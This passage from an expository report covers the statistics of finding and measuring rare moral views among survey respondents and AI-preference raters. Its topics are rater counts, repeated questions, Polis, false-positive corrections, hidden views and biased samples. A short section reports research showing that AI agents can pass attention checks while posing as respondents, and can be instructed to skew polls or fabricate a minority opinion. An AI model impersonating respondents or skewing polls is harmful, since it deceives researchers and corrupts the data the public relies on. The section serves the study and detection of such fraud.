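Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested how many raters per item are needed to learn a minority group's views. NUTMEG is a statistical model that estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters, along with how often each rater answers carelessly. They simulated 150 raters who answered at random 10% of the time on average. The majority and the minority disagreed on 20% of the items.

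When the minority made up 30% of the raters, five ratings per item were enough to estimate its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, more than 15 were needed. This is roughly the difference one would expect from the number of minority raters per item. Five raters from a pool with a 30% minority include 1.5 minority members on average, as do 15 raters from a pool with a 10% minority. For a 1% minority, reaching the same average takes 150 raters per item.

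Even NUTMEG's 92% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because always assuming that the minority agreed with the majority would give the right answer on 80% of the items. If all of NUTMEG's errors were on the 20% of items that divided the groups, it would be wrong on 40% of those.

Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend ensuring that each group has enough raters on each item, rather than just collecting more ratings. This takes far fewer ratings if the developer knows who belongs to the group. In a pool with 15 minority members and 135 others, the developer could send each of 500 items to two minority members and three others. Each minority member would judge about 67 items and everyone else about 11. The developer would then have to give the minority's answers less weight when estimating the views of the whole population.

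People who hold a rare moral position don't usually belong to a group the developer has a record of, but a direct question can identify them. The ten holders found by asking a pool of 1,000 people could then judge all 20 insect items, which would take 1,200 answers in total: 1,000 to the screening question and 200 to the items. Without screening, it would take 20,000 answers from randomly chosen people to get an average of ten holders on each item.

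### Why one answer per person is not enough

Suppose each person chooses once between poisoning the ants and sealing the gaps, and the answers split evenly. Half the population may firmly support each side. Or everyone may be torn and would answer differently on another day. Or nobody may accept either answer, and people picked one at random because the form required it.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of anonymous two-way choices can tell these populations apart, however many people answer. Asking each person twice separates the firm camps from the other two, and letting people decline to choose reveals the forced answers.

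| Population | Choose poison | Same person's two answers differ | Decline to choose if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone torn | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody accepts either answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Lasting disagreement is measured as how often two different people disagree, minus how often one person's two answers to the same question disagree. The difference is 50 percentage points for the population with two firm camps and zero for the other two populations. This distinction matters because a developer should average out random wavering, but might want a chatbot to treat two firm camps differently. If people reject both options, the developer should probably ask a better question.

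Repeating the question is especially useful for rare positions. If 1% of answers favour sealing the gaps, there may be a firm 1% minority, or everyone may pick that answer by mistake 1% of the time. When asked twice, one person in 100 would give the rare answer both times in the first case, but only one in 10,000 would in the second. By asking 299 people twice, the developer has a 95% chance of finding someone who gives the rare answer both times if the minority is real, and a 3% chance if it isn't.

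For the same task, the general guarantee from Saravanan and colleagues would require far more data, about 390,000 pairs of answers and 1.6 million single answers, because it has to hold for any population. The simple count works because it compares only two possibilities. It would be less reliable if a few careless people made most of the mistakes, which the next section discusses.

Both methods also assume that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. A developer can make that more plausible by leaving time between the questions or changing the wording, as long as the new wording describes the same position.

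Knowing which answers came from the same person also helps in estimating how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous choices cannot in general show which answer people value most on average. In one example, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but in the paper's model a medium summary beats either of them about 50.3% of the time. Training on these choices would therefore favour medium summaries, which nobody strongly prefers.

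If the developer knows which choices came from the same person, it can estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct for this. It doesn't need to know who the person is, so labelling all of a person's answers with the same random identification number is enough.

### Three options instead of two

A developer that can ask each person only once may be able to learn more by offering a third option. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, examine this with a model in which each person scores an answer by adding up its features, such as politeness or harm to animals, with their own weight on each. The chance of choosing answer *i* is

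exp(score of *i*) / (sum of exp(score) over all the options)

The developer can't work out how the weights are distributed across the population from one two-way choice per person. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every comparison comes out at 50%, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

The same cancellation can hide a small minority. Suppose that in one population 99% favour killing ants and 1% oppose it equally strongly, while in another 98% favour it and 2% have no preference. Every two-way comparison has the same expected result in both populations, because a supporter and an opponent of equal strength give the same average result as two people who answer by tossing a coin. So one answer per person could not show whether the minority exists, however many people were asked.

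A middle option can distinguish people with no preference from strong supporters and opponents. Suppose people choose between poisoning the whole ant nest, killing only the ants that come indoors, and sealing the gaps. Those with no preference pick the middle option a third of the time, while the others rarely do.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from economics to show that choices among three or more options are enough to recover the distribution of weights. The theorem has several conditions besides the scoring model:

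- There must be an unlimited number of people, though each needs to choose only once.
- The options must differ along every feature that matters, including by small amounts.
- The options a person sees must not depend on that person's views.
- Extreme weights must be rare enough. Technically, all the moments of the distribution must be finite and must not grow too fast.

The last condition rules out the Pareto law from the previous section, because some of its moments are infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't cover populations in which a few people feel vastly more strongly than the rest, although the distribution may still be recoverable in some of those cases.

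Finding a minority that is recoverable in principle may still take an unrealistically large sample. Suppose that people with a strong view in the two populations above choose the middle option 5% of the time. We calculate that telling the populations apart with about a 5% risk of error either way takes roughly 7,500 people who each make one three-way choice, or about 800 who each give two answers to the two-way question about poison and sealing the gaps. The third option is most useful when the developer can't contact the same people again.

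Their own experiment found a modest benefit from three-way choices. They simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made a single choice. The method groups people by their choices and trains a model for each group. After training on two-way choices, the best of these models predicted 52% and 55% of choices correctly for the two opposite personalities. After training on three-way choices, accuracy was 58% for both. Accuracy for the third personality fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained with knowledge of each person's personality reached 71% to 77%. The smallest group was 30% of the population, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a 1% minority.

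Another way to learn people's weights is to ask each person many different two-way questions. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this works if the questions are varied enough, but it takes at least as many questions as there are features, which may be a very large number. Their method also requires knowing how likely the person is to choose each answer, which can't be learned from a single choice. If someone would always refuse to poison ants, the formula gives an infinite difference in scores, so asking more questions of the same kind will not show how strongly that person feels.

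### When everyone votes on a few of many statements

Some platforms let participants write the questions. On Polis, which governments have used for public consultations, people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. This can bring up positions the organisers never considered, but there are usually too many statements for everyone to vote on all of them.

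*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, with about 33 votes per participant and 79 per statement. If 1% of people agree with a statement, there is a 45% chance that 79 randomly chosen voters will include none of them.

It is even harder to learn what else the holders of a rare position believe. If 332 participants each vote on 33 of 128 statements chosen at random, only about 22 will vote on both statements in any given pair. If 1% of people hold a position, the expected number of holders among those 22 is 0.2.

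Polis chooses statements partly at random, but its weighting puts unpopular ones at a disadvantage. The software boosts new statements, then favours those that attract agreement or separate the opinion groups. According to Gelauff, after ten votes a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejects, other things being equal, and after 30 votes it gets 961 times. (A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.) A statement such as "killing ants is a serious wrong" could therefore stop collecting votes before a second supporter sees it.

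The final report can hide small minorities too. Polis sorts participants into two to five opinion groups, and it reported only two groups in 75% of the conversations where the number was recorded. Three people out of 332 are very unlikely to get their own group.

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, look for a fairer way to summarise such a conversation than choosing the most popular statements, which can exclude even a large minority. If 51% of participants support one set of statements and 49% support another, the whole summary may come from the first.

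They instead require "justified representation". If at least *n*/*k* of the *n* participants all agree with some statement, at least one of them must agree with a statement in the *k*-statement summary. With 1,000 participants and a ten-statement summary, this protects groups of 100 or more. Protecting a group of ten would require 100 statements.

This is a weak guarantee, since 99 members of a group of 100 might agree with nothing in the summary, and the one who does might agree only with something bland, such as "people should be kind to animals". A stronger version guarantees more to larger groups. For example, if a group is twice the minimum size and its members all agree with the same two statements, at least one member must agree with two statements in the summary.

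Incomplete votes make even the weak guarantee hard to meet. Suppose half the participants support only statement A, while the other half support B and C. All three statements have 50% support, but a two-statement summary must include A to represent everyone. To discover this, the platform has to ask the same people about two of these statements, and 128 statements form 8,128 pairs.

Halpern and colleagues prove that if a platform decides in advance which statements to show, the number of participants needed can grow as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then require about 2,000 times as many people. If the platform instead uses earlier votes to decide what to show next, the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

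The guarantee still requires far more participants than an ordinary consultation has. For 128 statements, a ten-statement summary and 33 votes per person, the formula gives about 190 billion participants for a 95% chance of success. If the guarantee only has to protect groups twice as large, the number falls to about 110 million. Each participant must also vote on more statements than the summary contains, so a summary that protects groups of 1% would require more than 100 votes from each person.

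These are worst-case figures, and real conversations are much easier to summarise. In tests based on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 participants, each person cast 20 votes, and a statistical model filled in missing votes. In 83% of cases, the best adaptive method met a test that guarantees the stronger version. Picking the most popular statements met it in only 62%, even with access to every vote. But the longest summary had ten statements, so these results concern groups of at least 10%.

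In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) instead aim to choose statements so that as many people as possible agree with at least one. This goal protects a 1% group even less, because leaving the group out lowers the score by at most one percentage point.

A developer looking for rare positions should therefore keep all the statements and give unpopular ones enough votes. Polis automatically records a statement's author as agreeing with it, although Gelauff found that for 18.5% of the participants' statements that could be scored, the author's other votes predicted disagreement. If 1% of people share a position, a statement expressing it needs 299 votes for a 95% chance of finding a supporter besides the author. For 128 statements, that is about 38,000 votes, or almost 1,200 participants at 33 votes each.

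## Telling rare opinions from errors, jokes and silence

If one voter in 299 agrees that killing ants is a serious wrong, that voter may hold a rare position or may have pressed the wrong button. A few such mistakes hardly affect the estimate for a common position, but they can outnumber the people who really hold a rare one, because almost no one in the sample holds it and anyone who doesn't could agree by mistake.

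Two rates determine what a survey records. Sensitivity is the share of holders whom the survey records as holders. The false-positive rate is the share of non-holders whom it also records as holders, whether they misread the question, answered carelessly or were joking. If a share *p* of the population holds the position, then

recorded share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

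Suppose 1% of people hold the position, 90% of them say so (the survey's sensitivity), and 2% of everyone else appears to agree. The survey will record 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, which is nearly three times the true share. Only 31% of the people who appear to hold the position actually do. The table shows that percentage for other cases, all with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Prevalence | False-positive rate 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
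| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 71% |
| 1% | 90% | 65% | 31% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 15% | 4% | 2% |

Surveying more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. With 1,000 respondents, the interval around 2.9% runs from about 1.8% to 3.9%. With 100,000, it runs from 2.8% to 3.0%, and the developer will be very confident of a number that is far too high. False positives also make detection less reliable. If nobody holds a position and the false-positive rate is 2%, surveying 149 people still gives a 95% chance of finding at least one apparent holder.

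Careful survey design reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (Lumley, 2013) describes a large US survey that used well-tested questions and had people answer with the help of a computer to spare them embarrassment. Of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy, 45 said they had been virgins at the time.

### Correcting the recorded share

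A developer that knows both error rates can work backwards to the prevalence. Rearranging the formula gives

*p* = (recorded share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, that is (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests.

The trouble is that for a rare position, the correction subtracts two numbers of similar size. A small mistake about the false-positive rate then changes the result completely:

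| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2% (the true rate) | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 3% | −0.1% |

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a negative prevalence means the assumed rates don't fit the recorded share. Either the assumptions are wrong or the sample was unrepresentative by chance. Mistakes about the sensitivity affect the estimate much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the corrected prevalence only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

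Even if the developer knows both rates exactly, the correction makes the estimate less precise. Estimating the share of people who hold the 1% position to within a fifth of its value takes about 34,700 people instead of 9,500. In practice, the developer must also estimate the false-positive rate by asking the same question of people known not to hold the position. Using the variance formula in Edwards and colleagues, we calculate that the same precision would require about 24,000 such people, even if the main survey were infinitely large.

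A prevalence estimate corrected for false positives can be very imprecise when the false-positive rate was measured on few people. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of 225 women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The false-positive rate came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%.

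### The Holocaust question

An opt-in poll in December 2023 reported that 20% of US adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that the Center repeated the question in January 2024, with the same wording, among 5,140 adults on a panel it recruits by mail from a random sample of home addresses. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

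The polls also disagreed about abortion. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults said it should be legal only in special circumstances or never, compared with 23% in the repeat. So the problem extended beyond questions about the Holocaust and could also distort estimates of fairly common views.

The likely cause is what survey researchers call bogus respondents, who click through a survey as fast as they can to collect the reward. In February 2022, Pew Research Center had asked another opt-in sample whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of people who described themselves as Hispanic, although the true share rounds to zero. Bogus respondents may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past the screening questions, so a group that is hard to recruit can attract the most false members.

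If 3% of the young people in the December poll really held the view and all of them said so, about 17.5% of the others must have agreed falsely. That would make 85% of the apparent Holocaust deniers false positives. (Some of the gap could also come from who joins opt-in panels.)

A control question like the submarine one can show that a sample has a problem, but it doesn't supply a false-positive rate for every other question. Correcting the poll with the submarine question's rate of 12% gives a prevalence of 9%, still three times the figure from the random panel. The two questions came from different surveys, and people who answer carelessly may agree with one statement more readily than another.

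Even the 3% may be too high. The Center would not have worded the question this way, because people tend to agree with statements when they are confused or have no opinion, and "is a myth" is ambiguous.

### Small errors in large surveys

False-positive rates far below 2% can still cause problems when the sample is very large. In the best-known dispute over such errors, Richman, Chattha and Earnest used a large election survey in 2014 to argue that a small share of non-citizens vote in US elections.

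Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner replied in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* that simple mistakes could explain the result. Suppose a survey has 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens, and one citizen in 1,000 ticks the wrong box. About 19 citizens will appear as non-citizens. If 70% of them voted, the survey will seem to have found about 13 non-citizen voters even if no non-citizen voted. In the real survey, 85 people said in both 2010 and 2012 that they were not citizens, and official records showed no 2010 vote for any of them.

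In *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample*, Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017) replied that 85 people are too few, because a group of that size would contain no voters 32% of the time even if 1.3% of non-citizens voted. They also argued that the 0.1% error rate was too high, because many people who change their answer are non-citizens who had earlier claimed to be citizens. Among 9,430 people who had twice said they were citizens, only four (0.04%) said otherwise the third time. At that rate, they calculated, the chance that mistakes by citizens explained all 32 apparent non-citizen voters in the 2012 survey was about 1 in 6,000.

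This is a good objection to the claim that the true number is zero, but it doesn't show that the original estimate is right. By their own figures, we should expect about 15 of the 32 to be citizens who ticked the wrong box. The 0.04% is based on four people, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.11%. At the top of that range, mistakes alone would produce about 40 apparent non-citizen voters. The survey can't settle the question without better evidence about its errors.

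Some of that evidence came from asking people why they hadn't voted. In their answers, 192 self-reported non-citizens mentioned their immigration status, so they are very unlikely to have ticked the wrong citizenship box. Of the 102 who could be matched to official records, two had a recorded vote. However, matching errors also occur. Ansolabehere and colleagues describe a woman with a recorded vote who had twice said she wasn't registered.

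The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn about rare opinions from a survey like Anthropic's, which had 52,000 respondents. If one person in 10,000 holds a position, the survey would include about five real holders, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about 52 people who don't hold it.

### When the question produces the error

The way a survey counts answers affects how many people it wrongly records as holding an opinion. In studies of political violence, researchers commonly ask respondents how much violence by their own party is justified, and offer five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". They count the last four as support, so someone who picks an answer at random will appear to support violence 80% of the time.

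Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, tested how much this matters. They had people read a short news story about an attack and then asked which state it happened in. In their first study, 31% got this wrong. If all of them answered at random and nobody supported violence, the usual question would still show 24.8% support. This is an extreme case, since someone who forgets the state isn't necessarily answering at random, but the researchers report inflation of about that size in their own studies.

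They then asked about specific crimes and offered a neutral answer. The median estimate of support fell from 18.5% in earlier work to 2.9%, and they calculated that it was at most 6.86% even under generous assumptions about inattentive respondents. Kalmoe and Mason, who devised the criticised question, replied that violent views vary with the partisan context in both teams' data. Random answers would not vary this way, so some of the support is presumably real.

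A developer can reduce false positives before the survey starts by offering more answer options. If 5% of respondents answer at random, a yes-or-no question has a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The rate falls to 1% if the question has five answers and only one counts as holding the position.

Attentive people can produce false positives too. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, an institute at Ohio State University, describes a survey in which an AI interviewer asked people to explain their answers. Most of those who had said that violence or force could be justified had misunderstood the question. Some were thinking of legal pressure, others of historical struggles abroad. People may also interpret "Killing insects is wrong" differently, with one person thinking of a child pulling the legs off a beetle and another of a farmer spraying a field.

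### Answers written by AI

Bogus human respondents usually make rare positions look more common, but AI-written answers can make them look rarer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. But on a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, it never agreed with two statements, probably because of its safety training.

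If 10% of a sample consisted of agents like this, an antisocial position held by 1% of people would appear as 0.9%, which is a small loss. Open questions are more vulnerable, because real people also use AI to write their answers. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34% of respondents admitted to this. A colleague of Janet Xu, a professor at Stanford Graduate School of Business, noticed answers that seemed nonhuman. They were longer, had fewer typos and were suspiciously nice. If AI replaced a third of the 60 one-off positions in the earlier survey of 1,000 people with common ones, the estimated missing mass would fall from 6% to 4%, and the developer would overestimate how much of the population's views it had heard.

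Someone could also use agents to invent a minority opinion. Westwood showed that simple instructions could make the agent push a poll in a chosen direction. Ten such agents in a sample of 1,000 would make a position that nobody holds appear to have 1% support.

Researchers disagree about how often AI chatbots answer online surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a 2026 study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the tool.

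Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, also from 2026, found more AI agents. Verified humans failed its AI-detection tests about 2% of the time, while respondents failed them 6% of the time on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught every agent, the true shares of agents would be about 4%, 8% and 39% under the same correction formula.

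Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that critics lump together people who get help from AI, agents that a person sends to a single survey, and agents that operate unnoticed inside a survey panel. Operating unnoticed inside a panel is much harder, because the agent has to build up a credible account over many surveys. The distinction is useful, although one of the five authors works for Prolific and another has advised it. For rare positions, even the lowest estimates of the share of respondents who are agents are a concern, because if that share is 1%, there are as many agents as holders of a 1% position.

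### Answers without a settled view

People also give answers that don't express a stable opinion, even when they aren't making a mistake or joking. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people will answer a question they have never thought about, and answer differently if asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such answers in two datasets of people's ratings of AI prompts and responses.

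In one of them, PRISM, some raters scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 57% of them the rater had no real preference. These cases mostly involved greetings and other content that people are unlikely to have strong views about.

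Ratings on moral questions were unstable in a different way. When a chatbot agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, one rater scored the response 63 and later 85. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These raters may well have relevant values but weigh them differently from day to day. If someone thinks on half of all days that killing ants is a serious wrong, whether they hold that opinion is unclear, so the developer has to decide in advance how to count them.

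The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's inconsistency by comparing how much their scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of the same rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. In simulated panels of five raters, removing the inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

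That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. The filter removed half of the raters, and removing a random half would flip some verdicts too. The raters it removed were also more permissive than those it kept, and their opinions may be just as sincere.

The measure is particularly risky for people with unusual views. Suppose a rater thinks that poisoning ants is very harmful and killing malarial mosquitoes is not harmful at all. The rater looks inconsistent because those scores vary widely within the theme of harm to animals, while someone who gives every animal prompt a 10 looks perfectly consistent. A second test in the paper has a similar weakness, because it counted raters as inconsistent if they strongly disagreed with one researcher's judgment of which of two prompts was more harmful. The paper acknowledges that such raters might have "idiosyncratic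 value systems" and that filters can discard valid answers.

It is safer to ask a person the same question twice and compare only their own two answers, because this doesn't penalise anyone for disagreeing with other people or with the researcher. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Statistical models such as NUTMEG can also separate careless answers from dissent, but only if enough dissenters judge each item.

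### Holders who hide their view

Some people who hold a rare opinion don't admit it because they are ashamed or afraid. If 1% of people hold a position and half of those people deny it, a survey with no other errors will record 0.5%. Researchers have developed ways of asking that protect privacy, but these require very large samples when the position is rare.

In a list experiment, half of the respondents see, for example, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. The difference between the two averages estimates the sensitive position's prevalence. This estimate is imprecise because people vary a lot in how many of the harmless statements they agree with. If the variance of that number is 1, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

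*List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist, 2018) shows that careless answers also distort estimates. When the list is one statement longer, people who pick a number at random will pick one that is higher by half a statement on average. If 2% of respondents do this, a position that nobody holds will seem to be held by 1%. The more elaborate statistical method that Ahlquist tested was even more sensitive to errors.

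Randomized response uses a random event to hide each person's view. For example, respondents privately roll a die, say "yes" if it shows a one, say "no" if it shows a six, and otherwise answer truthfully. This creates a false-positive rate of one-sixth and a sensitivity of five-sixths, which the correction formula can correct for. The developer knows these rates exactly, provided everyone follows the rules. But if 5% of the people who roll a one refuse to say "yes", the estimate drops by 1.25 percentage points, which is more than the total support for a position held by 1% of people.

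| Method | People needed to measure a 1% position to within a fifth |
| --- | --- |
| Direct question, no errors | 9,500 |
| Direct question, 90% sensitivity and 2% false-positive rate, both known exactly | 34,700 |
| Randomized response with a die | 310,000 |
| List experiment with a variance of 1 | 3.8 million |

The developer also can't use these methods to find out whom to talk to. With the die, if 1% of people hold a position, only about 5% of those who say "yes" to it hold it. Indirect questions are more useful for common views that many people hide. If 20% of the population held a view and half of them denied it, a direct question would be off by 10 points, while a list experiment with 10,000 people would have a margin of error of about 4 points. For rare positions, it's better to ask directly and make honesty easier by letting people respond anonymously and without an interviewer.

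Others skip the question. If 0.5% of respondents say they hold a position and 5% don't answer, the share of holders in the sample could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.5%. In the HIV study, 19 of 244 women refused the test, and Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled those who refused in age, education and two other respects. This works only if refusal is unrelated to infection among women who are alike in those four respects. In a moral survey, people who skip a question about slavery because they approve of it would break the equivalent assumption.

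### Checking the apparent holders

When a survey finds a rare position, the developer can check the people who seem to hold it. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) is a good model. In 2020, an official US survey reported that 4% of Americans drank or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves from the virus. Litman and colleagues asked the same questions and got 4% again, but they also added checks.

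The simplest check is to repeat the question. This exposes occasional slips, as the previous section showed, but it is much less effective if a few careless people cause most of the errors. In each row of the table, 1% of first answers express the rare position.

| Source of the rare answers | Same answer to the same question again | Consistent answer when agreeing means the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
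| Everyone slips 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2% of people answer at random | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% of people always say yes | 1% | 0% |
| 1% of people are joking | 1% | 1% |
| 1% of people hold the position | 1% | 1% |

Asking the same question twice doesn't detect people who agree with everything. The developer can detect them by reversing the second question, for instance by asking whether it is acceptable to kill an ant, but this won't catch people who are determined to joke.

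Items about impossible things catch some of the rest. In the first of two samples, 5.8% of respondents told Litman and colleagues that they had suffered a fatal heart attack, and 12% claimed to know the meaning of "wuttlet", an invented word. These items should concern facts, because a developer that used an absurd-sounding moral position instead might exclude people who sincerely hold it. Using too many items also excludes sincere people. Three items that each catch 5% of them by accident would remove about 14% of those who really hold a rare opinion.

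In the second sample, 473 people passed the attention checks and the impossible item, but 12 of them said they had swallowed a cleaning product. Litman and colleagues asked those 12 whether they had meant to give that answer, and only three confirmed it. Two of the three had swallowed it by accident. The third claimed to weigh 1,900 pounds and gave a string of random letters as an explanation. That left no credible case of deliberate swallowing, although by the rule of three the true share could be as high as 0.65%.

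When a survey asks people to confirm a rare moral position, adding "or did you choose this by mistake?" makes it easy for someone embarrassed by their view to disown it. The developer can make the question less pointed by also asking people to confirm a few common answers.

Asking for reasons reveals misunderstandings, as it did with political violence. The questions should check whether people understood what they were asked and meant their answer, not whether they can defend it. "It just feels wrong" is a good reason for not killing ants. The developer should keep the original answers, because IDEA found signs that the AI interviewer's questions changed people's opinions. A well-written reason no longer proves much, since an AI can write one. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of checks instead of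 relying on attention checks or AI detectors alone.

The most reliable check is to interview the people who appear to hold a rare opinion again, in person or by video. In a US study of adolescents that Litman and colleagues describe, 253 people reported on a questionnaire that they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers then visited them and could confirm only two of these reports.

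Re-interviewing also requires surveying far fewer people than correcting the total with a formula. Suppose again that 1% of people hold a position, and that the survey has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Surveying 10,600 people would produce about 305 apparent holders. If interviews with all of them correctly identified the roughly 95 who really hold the position, the developer could estimate the prevalence to within a fifth of its true value, as long as it knew the sensitivity. To get the same precision from the formula alone, the developer would have to survey 34,700 people and know the false-positive rate precisely.

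But interviewing the apparent holders can't show how many other people hid their view. In this example, about 10,300 people said they didn't hold the position, and only one in 970 of them was hiding it.

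## Reaching the people who hold rare positions

Follow-up interviews only help with people who answered the survey, and some people who hold rare positions never will, such as ascetics who shun computers. People who think AI companies are doing something seriously wrong are also unlikely to want to work for one as raters.

If holders take part at a fraction *r* of everyone else's rate, their share of the sample will be about

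*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

For a prevalence of 1% and an *r* of 30%, that is 0.3%. The formula doesn't contain the sample size, so, as with false positives, surveying more people won't correct the error. With 100,000 respondents, the 95% interval would run from 0.27% to 0.34%.

| Holders' participation relative to others | Share of the sample that holds a 1% position | People for a 95% chance of a holder |
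| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 299 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 991 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2,968 |
| 1% | 0.01% | about 29,700 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

A developer who knew *r* could correct the estimate, but *r* depends on people who didn't answer. If the sample shows 0.3%, guessing that *r* is 20% gives a prevalence of 1.5%, and guessing 50% gives 0.6%.

The survey method alone can produce the last row of the table. Kalton and Anderson mention in *Sampling Rare Populations* (1986) that random telephone surveys in the US underrepresented deaf people, which calling more numbers would not have fixed.

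### How much a biased sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of any sample average into three factors:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The first factor, *ρ*, measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and holding the opinion. The second measures data quantity and depends on *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample. The third measures the difficulty of the problem. It is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population, which is 0.5 for an evenly split question and about 0.1 for a 1% position. The formula is exact for any sample, however it was collected, as long as the recorded answers are true.

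Setting this error equal to the standard error of a random sample gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*) *ρ*²)

Suppose 80,000 of 250 million adults volunteer, and the correlation between volunteering and opinion is 0.005. Then *f*, the fraction who volunteer, is 0.00032, and the volunteers' average is about as accurate as one from 13 random respondents. On an evenly split question, it would be off by 14 percentage points, although the usual margin of error would be 0.35 points.

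In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that supporters volunteer about 1.8 times as often as opponents, which is easy to imagine for a subject that one side cares about more. The correlation can't be large because only one adult in 3,125 joins.

Meng estimated the correlation from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. For supporting Donald Trump, it was about −0.005, which would make the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, about as informative as those of 400 people chosen at random. Meng reports in *Big Data and Small Surveys* that for supporting Hillary Clinton, the average correlation across states was close to zero. So the same survey can be good for one question and bad for another. The developer can't tell from the sample which questions it is good for, because it includes nobody who didn't take part.

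Meng also argues that population size matters when sampling isn't random. If the correlation stays the same, the error relative to a random sample's grows with the square root of the population size. But the correlation would usually change with population size. If supporters always join 1.8 times as often as opponents, the error is 14 points whether 80,000 or 800,000 people join, and whether they come from one country or the whole world. Relative participation rates are therefore easier to reason about than correlations when planning a survey.

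Effective sample size is also a poor measure of how likely a sample is to include someone who holds a rare position. If holders of a 1% position join at 30% of the usual rate, the 80,000 volunteers estimate its prevalence only about as accurately as 200 random people would. But the volunteers include about 240 holders, compared with about two among 200 random people. If no holders join at all, the formula still gives an effective sample size of 99, even though a random sample of that size would have a 63% chance of including a holder.

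A large biased sample can therefore be very useful for discovering positions and nearly useless for measuring them.

### The vaccination surveys

Researchers can rarely calculate the correlation because they don't know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since the US government counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the official count with three surveys from the first half of 2021.

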